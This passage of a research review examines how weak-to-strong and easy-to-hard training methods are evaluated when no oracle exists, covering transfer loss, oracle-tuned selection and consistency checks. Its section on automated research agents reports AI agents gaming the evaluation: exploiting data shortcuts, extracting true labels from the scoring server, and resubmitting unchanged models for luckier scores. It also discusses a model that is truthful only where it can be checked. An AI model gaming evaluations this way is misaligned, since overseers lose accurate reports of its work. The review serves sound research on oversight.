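|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer and the weak model uses them to choose a label. Le and colleagues propose ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal activity moves far from that of an untrained copy. The penalty is meant to preserve general knowledge that narrow training would overwrite. They chose its strength using only source data, as the design requires.

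The transfer loss is the same in every row because neither A nor B depends on the method. The paper's full accuracy results confirm the figure: the 24 values of A − B average 5.22 points, though they range from −7.3 to 13.9. The average is 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness, where one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, lowers the average. In all four pairs with PKU as the held-out dataset, models trained on another dataset's true labels scored higher than the model trained on PKU's own, so A was not an upper limit there. Even a one-billion-parameter Llama supervisor trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scored 90.75% on PKU, against 89.28% for the model trained on PKU's labels. The reason is unclear. Without those four pairs, the average transfer loss is 7.4 points.

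A student can have a high PGR in the training domain and still score well below the ceiling in the test domain. In one case, Llama models learned from Anthropic's helpfulness data. On that dataset, the supervisor scored 69.47%, the student 72.60% and the ceiling model 72.64%, so PGR was 98.7%. On HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset, the student scored 68.85%, while the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored 79.34%. This 10.49-point gap is the sum of a transfer loss of 11.58 points and a loss from weak labels of −1.09. The second loss is negative because the student slightly outscored the strong model trained on Anthropic's true labels, although with 915 test pairs this could easily be chance. The supervisor scored 64.26% on HelpSteer3, so the student's PGR there is 30% if the ceiling model learned from HelpSteer3's labels and 131% if it learned from Anthropic's.

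A high PGR in the source domain therefore supports only the claim that weak labels worked about as well as true labels from that domain. On average, this claim also held up well on the held-out datasets. With plain training, students trained on weak labels scored 1.01 points lower than those trained on true labels in the source domain, and 1.15 points lower on the held-out datasets. But perfect supervision in the source domain would still have left the student about five points short, and source PGR doesn't measure this shortfall because its ceiling model is both trained and tested in the source domain.

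On average, the source scores were better at ranking the methods. ANCHOR had the smallest gap in both settings and SEAM the largest, and only the two nearly tied methods in between changed places. For individual pairs, the ranking could be badly wrong. When Qwen models learned from HelpSteer3, ANCHOR was the best of the four methods in the source and SEAM the worst, but on Anthropic's helpfulness data ANCHOR was the worst, at 56.8%, and SEAM the best, at 67.6%.

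Some of the transfer loss probably comes from oracles that disagree. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, HelpSteer3's from several human annotators, and RAIL's from a set of criteria for responsible AI. The better answer is also the longer one in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 34% of RAIL's pairs. A model that correctly learns one dataset's preferences will get some of another's wrong. This disagreement would make λ larger in the domain-adaptation bound, because no single model does well on both datasets. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from that of changes in prompts and writing style. The 5.2 points therefore don't estimate what a developer would lose on a task where the standard of correctness stays the same.

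### Supervisors who label unfamiliar data

In those experiments, the supervisor stayed in the domain it knew and the student moved to a new one. Jeon and colleagues instead trained the supervisor in one domain, had it label data from another, and trained the student on those labels. Their supervisor was like a radiologist who learned on one hospital's scanner and now has to read images from a different machine. This setup may be closer to the target domain, where people would be judging work unlike anything they had checked before.

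In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled photographs with distortions such as blur, noise and fog. The student was a DINO model. PGR was 74% on undistorted photographs, but fell to 44% for changes in colour saturation, 10% for heavy JPEG compression and −9% for glass blur. Averaged over two versions of the experiment, PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 distortions. Many of those values were close to zero, and the count was six with the original AlexNet and 14 with retrained copies.

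The main problem seems to be how inaccurate the supervisor, AlexNet, became on distorted images. It was right on 56% of undistorted photographs, 38% of compressed ones and 11% of those with glass blur. Changes in contrast give the clearest example of weak labels failing to bring out the strong model's knowledge. The ceiling model, which is the strong model trained on true labels, reached 52% on these images. The student reached about 10% after training on labels from AlexNet, which was right on only 9%.

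The same thing happened with more natural changes, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from another hospital and satellite images from a different period. Across the three datasets, the supervisors averaged 45.6%, the students 46.8% and the ceiling models 81.2%, so the students recovered about 3% of the gap between the supervisor and ceiling averages. In the same set of experiments, plain training had recovered about 61% of the gap on ordinary photographs. A developer who expected a similar share elsewhere would have greatly overestimated the students' performance.

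Results on text were less discouraging. When the supervisor labelled product reviews by unfamiliar customers, PGR with plain training fell from 31% to 11% for Llama models and from 53% to 30% for Qwen models of similar size. When a supervisor trained on helpfulness preferences labelled harmlessness preferences, PGR was 22%, against 23% for a supervisor trained on harmlessness. But students in the shifted condition had more training examples, three times as many in the preference experiment, which could hide part of the drop in PGR caused by the shift.

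Jeon and colleagues also tried several supervisors at once. In their method, RAVEN, the student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors agree. Training on the full set then adjusts both the student and the weight given to each supervisor. With three supervisors, average PGR on the image datasets was 16%, compared with 10% for averaging their labels and 2% for a single supervisor. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the largest weight, even though the method used no true labels to compare them.

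This works because the supervisors' average tends to resemble the best supervisor. The student learns something close to the average, and the weights then shift towards the supervisors who agree with it. If most supervisors make the same mistake, this process should favour those who make it most consistently. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues accept that this may not capture how human experts differ.

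### From easy questions to hard ones

In many target domains, the tasks are of a familiar type but too hard for people to check. A developer could train a model on easy tasks, which people can label reliably, and hope that it applies what it has learned to the hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization.

Hase and colleagues measured it with supervision gap recovered, the share of the benefit of hard training questions that easy ones provide. Their datasets covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and school mathematics. They defined difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect what makes questions hard for people:

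- school grade or level
- an expert's rating
- the type of thinking required
- length of the question
- length of the answer
- number of reasoning steps

The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the answer.

In the main experiment, the prompt for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters included eight or ten solved examples. Easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on all six human measures, although the 72% for trivia, mentioned earlier, is very uncertain. On the science questions, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this hardly depends on the examples' difficulty. Examples that taught only the answer format did not have the same effect.

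The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. For college questions, training on high-school examples recovered nearly the whole performance gap, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. It is impressive that third-grade science helps with college physics at all, but the trend suggests that easier examples would help less with tasks that no person can do.

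Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They ignored human opinions of difficulty and used the answers that more than 4,000 language models had given to each of six benchmarks. From these they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, using a formula from educational testing:

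probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. The estimates of ability and difficulty are the values that best fit all the recorded answers, so a question is rated hard if even able models tend to miss it.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained each of seven models (up to 14 billion parameters) on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, training on the easiest group improved results on other easy questions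 but not on the harder half. Training on school science questions changed almost nothing at any difficulty level, while training on school mathematics transferred moderately well for Qwen models but not for Llama models.

Different definitions of difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. If the questions people find hard were no harder for models than the ones people find easy, moving from one set to the other would not change the difficulty for the model, and good transfer would be unsurprising. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are only weakly related. The strongest correlation between model difficulty and a human measure was 0.56, for answer length on one set of mathematics problems. Most correlations were near zero, and on MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models (−0.28).

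This can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues found that models did get less accurate as human difficulty rose, so their hard questions were harder for models too. Their results also held with the measure based on smaller models. Another reason is that the two studies report different quantities. If training on hard questions raises accuracy by five points and training on easy questions raises it by four, the supervision gap recovered is 80%, but a table of gains shows only four points. Kordi and colleagues could not calculate this ratio because they used all the questions in each group for training, which left none for testing a model trained at the same level. Where training on easy questions did not help with the hardest group, training on equally hard questions might not have helped much either.

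The starting models also differed. Hase and colleagues mostly used models that had only learned to predict text, so a few examples could bring out a lot of unused ability. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, which had less to gain. They also adjusted all of the models' parameters over five passes through the data, which could do more damage.

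How hard a task is for people determines whether they can label it, and how hard it is for the model affects whether the model has any ability for training to elicit. If a task is hard for people but the model already knows how to do it, the results of Hase and colleagues are more relevant. If the task is also at the limit of the model's ability, the results of Kordi and colleagues suggest that easy training data will help little. A developer without an oracle may find it hard to tell which situation applies.

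### Data unlike the usual benchmarks

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the data to reflect ways they expect real tasks to differ from benchmarks. They tested easy-to-hard methods and unsupervised elicitation, which is meant to get true answers from a model without any labels.

One unsupervised method is to have the model label some examples, put those labels in its prompt, and repeat. Another is to search the model's internal activity for a direction that gives a claim and its denial confident, opposite scores, in the hope that this direction represents truth. The easy-to-hard method trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to the real task.

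Such methods may pick up the most prominent distinction in the data, which need not be truth. To test this, Canavan and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had each method choose between a right and a wrong solution. They then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had got the answer in one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. Models thus seem to be much more sensitive to somebody's opinion than to style, which matters because the target domain will be full of human opinions.

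LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, gave a more natural test. Each statement has a label for whether it is accurate and another for whether it leans left or right, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked about political leaning, and almost all still did when it asked about accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many directions in the model's internal activity. Those methods did not help in a similar test on online comments, where most methods detected toxicity about as well as or better than sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

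Domains can also differ in their balance of true and false items. Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of each, and some methods, such as the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, relied on this. But most code a reviewer sees contains no backdoor. When every GSM8K solution in the training data was correct, the two main methods based on internal activity became significantly worse at recognising wrong ones. Surprisingly, they did as well as before, or better, when every training solution was wrong.

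Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. The classifier trained on number comparisons instead of these sequences reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an eight-billion-parameter one. It is odd that training on statements about numbers would work best for detecting malware, and a result that depends so much on the model is weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

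Finally, some questions have no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be the case. A good method should give correct solutions high truth scores, wrong solutions low ones and political claims something in between. They measured this with relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

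The calculation gives the two sets equal weight. If half the solutions score +1, the other half −1, and every political claim 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the political claims also split evenly between +1 and −1, it is 50%. Relative confidence was below 60% for every method without access to the true labels, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The methods failed in different ways. In a summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues explain that some unsupervised methods had learned only to separate mathematics from politics. The method that repeatedly reuses the model's own labels ended up rating all the liberal answers as correct. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and it probably made the difference between subjects easier to find than it would be in practice. They did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes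 the model.

They tried combining several methods, and combining unsupervised training with easy labelled data. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

These failures would be hard to notice in use. On LIAR, a method that has learned political leaning still confidently sorts the statements into two groups, and a reviewer who can't check the facts may find the results plausible, especially if they favor the side whose statements are labeled true. A detector that misses malicious programs produces the same output as a working detector when there are none to find. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could measure the method's accuracy there, so a developer might not discover that it doesn't work until after a serious failure.

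The experiments were slightly easier than real use. An unsupervised classifier may find a direction that separates true claims from false ones without showing which end corresponds to the true claims. Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the better score, which required the labels. They recommend testing future methods on data with the difficulties expected in the intended use. This would catch many of the failures they found, but it would miss failures caused by difficulties that nobody thought to include.

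## What happens when methods are tuned to the oracle's score

Canavan and colleagues used true labels to decide which end of a direction stood for truth. This took only one yes-or-no answer from the oracle, but such an answer can change the score greatly, since a direction that sorts 80% of claims correctly when read one way sorts only 20% correctly when read the other way. They disclosed this choice, but researchers make many others while looking at the oracle's scores, such as when to stop training, which settings and random seeds to use, and which method to publish. True labels can therefore raise a method's score even if none of its steps use them. In the target domain, nobody can make these choices by looking at the right answers, so a result obtained that way is too optimistic.

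### Stopping at the best moment

A student's accuracy often peaks during training and then falls, and only someone with an oracle can stop at the peak. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the peak typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data for reward models, which is a lot given how little plain training recovered on that task. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 points higher at the peak than at the end of training.

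A developer without an oracle can set aside some weakly labelled examples and stop training when the student agrees most with their labels. Burns and colleagues used this rule in their language experiments. Stopping by the true labels, which they describe as cheating, beat it by 10 points, and the legitimate rule captured only about a third of the benefit. Some of that benefit may be noise, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value.

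*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why it matters when training stops. In its simplified model with plentiful data, the student goes through an early phase in which it fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the wrongly labelled ones. In the paper's experiments, accuracy often fell after this phase to about the supervisor's level or lower. Early stopping is not always necessary in this setting, but when it is, the whole gain can depend on when the developer stops training, which they would have to decide without seeing the student's accuracy.

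### Choosing settings, seeds and methods

Most methods also have settings that someone must choose. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests a formula for predicting how well students will do with different supervisors. In two of the experiments, the researchers used the same settings for every dataset. In the third, they tuned the settings for each dataset, using ranges that allow 98 combinations, and reported the best result. Someone using the formula in a target domain could not identify the best combination without knowing how well the students really did. When the researchers varied the settings in the second experiment, most combinations still gave useful predictions, so the formula probably does not depend entirely on tuning.

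Choosing the best of many attempts raises the score even if all the attempts are equally good. Suppose ten methods each have a true PGR of 0.30, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will score about 0.38 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.43. The same happens if the attempts are runs of one method with different random seeds. Training the winner again with new seeds and scoring it on new questions would bring its score back to about 0.30.

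Repeating the test will not reveal that a method exploits a peculiarity of one dataset, because the method really is better on that dataset and will score well there every time. It may be no better on other data, and researchers can find out only by testing it there.

Choosing which method to publish has the same effect. EleutherAI reported all of its variations on weak-to-strong training. If it had published only the confidence loss, its most promising variation, readers would not have known how many others had failed.

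Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their student models against true labels many times while developing their methods. They held out GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks during this process. According to their appendix, they tuned settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. The median results cover all 22, but the appendix also plots each dataset separately and identifies the eight, so readers can check whether the methods did better on those. This is a sensible precaution for a small team trying a few dozen ideas, but it is less clear what would be enough for a search that tries hundreds.

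### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran such a search at Anthropic and published the results in April 2026. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong student on weak labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents could read each other's findings and copy each other's code. The researchers removed all true labels from the workspaces, but an agent could send its predictions to a scoring server as often as it liked and get back a PGR.

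Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. In a separate run without assigned starting directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas but, according to Anthropic, still reached almost three times the human result.

The comparison is uneven, because the agents could try far more ideas and see a score for each. But picking the highest of many noisy scores can't explain most of the difference. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the example above, 0.97 would be about 15 standard deviations above 0.23. The agents must have found something that works on this dataset, but we don't know how much of it works elsewhere.

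The highest-scoring method that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail reached 0.93. It works as follows:

1. The strong model reads each pair of answers in both orders. A search through its internal activity looks for a direction that gives confident, opposite verdicts when the answers swap places. The weak labels determine which end of the direction means "better", since the method chooses the end that agrees with most of them.
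2. The method compares the direction's verdict with the weak label on each training example. Examples on which they agree get a high weight, and the others get a very low one.
3. The strong model trains for one pass on a sample that favours the examples with high weights.
4. The method makes small random changes to the model's trainable parameters. It moves towards changes that make the model's verdicts more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places. It measures this on 200 unlabelled training examples.
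5. It repeats the whole process with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

No step uses a true label. The first and fourth rely on consistency, which anyone can measure without an oracle. But the agents could try different versions of each step and keep those with the highest PGR, so the oracle influenced the method's design even though the method runs without it.

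### Shortcuts the test sets did not expose

Some of the agents' ideas raised the score without getting better supervision from the weak model. On a task that involved judging whether solutions to math problems were right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to accept that answer. On a coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked.

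The researchers had collected programs for the coding task from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate the data. This made another shortcut possible. The agents worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, then used the fact that some groups contained more correct programs than others.

Agents also abused the scoring server. In one approach, they trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the highest score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. They could also learn true labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a 1,000-question test with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, which reveals the label if the server reports the score precisely enough. Agents used this method on the few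 questions they were least sure about.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had included test questions from a different source or difficulty level than the training data, which is a standard way to catch shortcuts, but it did not work here. The new mathematics questions came from AIME, a well-known competition, and the new coding questions were harder problems from the same collection. The most common answer to a competition problem is still usually right, and running a program shows whether it works however hard the problem is. Each model's style probably remained recognisable too. A change of test data exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut relies on, and none of the researchers had predicted these patterns. The agents' PGR also included the new questions, so a search that raised the score was adapting to them too.

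Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They had also chosen the chat data for the main search because it was more resistant to such tricks. The 0.97 score therefore probably didn't come from the shortcuts they found, but it was still measured on data that guided the search.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

To see how much of the improvement was general, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Its score on code was about half its score on chat, but still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics, but on code it made the student worse than its supervisor. This method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much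 less accurate for code.

These are better tests than the original score because the agents had not developed the two methods on this data. However, the researchers allowed the settings, though not the method itself, to change for each new dataset. If they chose the settings by PGR, they used some oracle information again. The supervisor and student also stayed the same, so the results do not show how the methods would work with other models.

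The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers are more helpful. The method treats each weak label as evidence and combines it with the strong model's own prediction. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, it had scored 0.78, well below the best.

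Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on similar examples, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

The corrected label therefore favours B. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's predictions to improve its estimate of the supervisor's errors, and then corrects the labels again.

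On the production data, this improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the main reason was that the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example, if the strong model gave A a 50% chance, the formula would return 70% and leave the supervisor's label unchanged. They suspect they asked the model in the wrong way, by having it choose "A" or "B" immediately. Letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer, might have produced clearer preferences.

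This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also accept the more general explanation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to find them. Ideas from small models may work less well on large ones, and some that failed on small models might succeed on large ones. One failed trial of one method cannot establish which explanation is right, but it does show that a PGR of 0.78 after an extensive search was a poor predictor of the benefit in a new setting.

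### A second search with more safeguards

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a similar search with more precautions in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to behave better in ten respects, such as not deceiving people, not giving up a correct answer to please the user, and not obeying instructions hidden in a document they are processing (prompt injection). Five agents worked on each problem.

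Each benchmark was scored by headroom closed, the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed. PGR was not used because there was no weak supervisor. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

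The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each figure is too high, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The winning methods also beat the ideas that 28 human safety researchers submitted for seven of the problems. But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, so part of the agents' advantage came from access to the oracle.

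The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, which made it much harder to extract individual answers. Each problem also had a benchmark that stayed hidden throughout the search. On all ten of these, the highest-scoring method did better than the untrained model, though that is a low bar. The hidden benchmarks were also a less demanding check than moving from chat to code, because the researchers required each one to test the same form of misbehaviour as the benchmarks used in the search. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of new games from the same collection.

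Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark again to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an untouched test of the chosen methods. As a fresh test they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and they kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is more encouraging than the April production trial, but the change in models was smaller, since the larger ones were still open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

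For two of the problems, they also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The table gives audit scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method's place in the search | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Moving from the middle to the top raised the benchmark score but made little or no difference to the audit. This would be expected if the later gains were mostly specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note other possible explanations, such as that the small models could not become much safer. Four methods for each of two problems are too few to decide between these explanations.

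### Checks that a search can wear down

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the winning methods did worse than the untrained model on a test of following instructions precisely. The appendix reports losses on all ten problems, including losses of 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed the check because it had only 200 questions and could detect only losses above roughly 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary states that the methods worked on unseen evaluations and on larger models without degrading the models' abilities, but the claim about abilities is too strong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also wrote in the first version of the report that the methods preserved general capability, but they qualified this with "largely" in the revised version.

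The same thing happened in a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly increased refusals of harmless ones. The method with the highest safety score, 48, failed this check. The winner scored 21.6 and barely passed, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit. When a search tries hundreds of methods and keeps the best one that passes, the winner will often have needed all of the check's margin of error to pass. A check that is adequate for one method chosen in advance can therefore be too weak for the winner of a large search.

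A single hidden benchmark can also mislead because a method may do well on it and still fail on others. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents raise the score on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there and 69.4% on the hidden benchmark, but 2% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks for the same problem. Researchers who had checked only the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked generally. Three larger searches on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also used one benchmark each, and the winners' average change on three others was close to zero.

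The most ambitious part of the August study used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The April trial, which failed, was a different test. In April, the researchers moved a finished method to a production model, whereas in August the agent searched on the production-scale model itself. The 65% is also a score on the same audit that guided the search, so it shows that an agent can raise such a score on a capable model, but it is not direct evidence that the training would help with problems the audit does not cover.

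### Rules for a sound test

The simplest rule is to keep some domains out of the search entirely. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend this after their own altered test sets failed, and they also suggest using several domains during the search. The held-out domains should differ in how their data was produced, as well as in topic or difficulty, because many of the shortcuts came from how the researchers had assembled the data. There should be more than one held-out domain, since a method can do well on a single hidden benchmark and fail on others.

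Researchers should also limit how often anyone can consult the oracle, but a limit alone may not be enough. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that a limit stopped the abuse of their server only when it allowed around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and found the same tricks. Reporting scores only to the nearest 0.05 would make it harder to learn individual labels, though agents could still get information by changing many predictions at once.

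Ending the search early is an unreliable substitute. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies the same problem in searches for the best settings of ordinary machine-learning models. With one search program, stopping early worsened the final test result almost as often as it improved it. It sometimes prevented the search from fitting noise, but at other times it ended the search before a good setting was found.

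Fixing the method before the final test is also important. In August, each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result and could not change the description afterwards. This prevents an agent from inventing a reason for a lucky result, but it does not prevent selection, because the researchers still picked a winner from about 150 such descriptions after seeing the scores. To rule out selection, they would have to specify one method, its settings, its number of seeds and its rule for ending training before opening the final test. The April transfer tests met this standard only in part, because the settings could still change.

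Monitoring the agents is useful but can't replace these rules. Chen and colleagues had a model read the records of 1,601 attempts, and it confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported winner. The researchers point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself. Monitoring also doesn't address the luck that remains in the best attempt's score when every attempt follows the rules.

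A final test that follows all these rules can be used only once. If the method fails and the researchers revise it, the domain has become part of the search, and they need a new one. They also have to publish the failure, or readers will see only the methods that happened to pass. Domains with a trustworthy oracle are limited, and an automated search can use them up quickly. Spending $18,000 on another search is much easier than finding a new set of questions, checking the answers and keeping them from everyone who works on the method.

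## Evidence that can be had where no oracle exists

A developer without an oracle can still learn something from the target domain itself. People who can't confirm that an answer is right may still be able to see that two answers contradict each other, or that one possible answer is wrong. Some target domains have an oracle that is too expensive to use on more than a few cases.

### Answers that cannot all be right

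In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong whatever happens in the tournament, though the check does not reveal which one.

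Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess so much better than any human that people can't reliably check its evaluation of a single position. But if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board should not change who is winning. The researchers applied these changes to 200,000 such positions. In 0.6% of cases, the program's evaluations of the original and changed versions differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Letting the program search eight times as many moves before each evaluation reduced failures on the various chess checks only by a factor of about three to seven. When the researchers searched for positions that would cause failures, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions.

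Checks like these work even on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to grant a suspect bail. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for decisions on 1,560 real cases, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

For yes-or-no questions, contradictions also give a minimum error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair must have opposite answers. If the model gives the same answer to both questions in 100 pairs, it has made at least 100 mistakes in 2,000 answers, so its error rate on these questions is at least 5%. The error rate could be much higher, because the model may be wrong about both questions in any of the other 900 pairs.

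A model can therefore pass every check and still be wrong. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen, and it would also pass the World Cup check. A more worrying case is a model with coherent but false beliefs. A model that imitated the doctors of 1980 would say that stress causes stomach ulcers, that rest helps to cure them and that antibiotics do not, and these answers are consistent with one another.

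Passing one check is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of question pairs with a large contradiction between the two forecasts fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But rewording caused a large change in the forecast on 17.3% of questions, up from 12.5%, and the model did no better on a check of conditional probabilities. A model trained to pass the known checks may still fail others. Training can also produce the wrong kind of consistency, as when some of the unsupervised methods that Canavan and colleagues tested sorted claims by politics instead of accuracy.

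Consistency checks may help detect a model that tells the truth only where somebody could check, which oracle tests cannot do. Suppose such a model correctly reports that a short function deletes files, because people can read the function. It then repeats its supervisor's mistaken belief that the million-line program containing the function never deletes anything. If people can establish that the program runs the function, they can see that the two answers contradict each other. This works only if somebody finds a link between a question people can check and one they can't, and if the model does not adjust its answers to keep them consistent.

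### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the illness is not a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial labels to estimate how often a model is right. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, each in a different expert's field. For every question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in that expert's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a partial label that rules out one answer.

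Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and the model is right with probability A. The estimate for questions with a partial label works as follows:

1. If the model is right, it never gives the ruled-out answer.
2. If the model is wrong, it has given one of three wrong answers. The expert has ruled out one of these three at random, so the model's answer is the ruled-out one a third of the time.
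3. The model therefore gives the ruled-out answer with probability (1 − A)/3.
4. Let q be the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer. Then 1 − q = (1 − A)/3, so A = 3q − 2.

A model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time is thus right about 70% of the time. With K possible answers, the formula becomes

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

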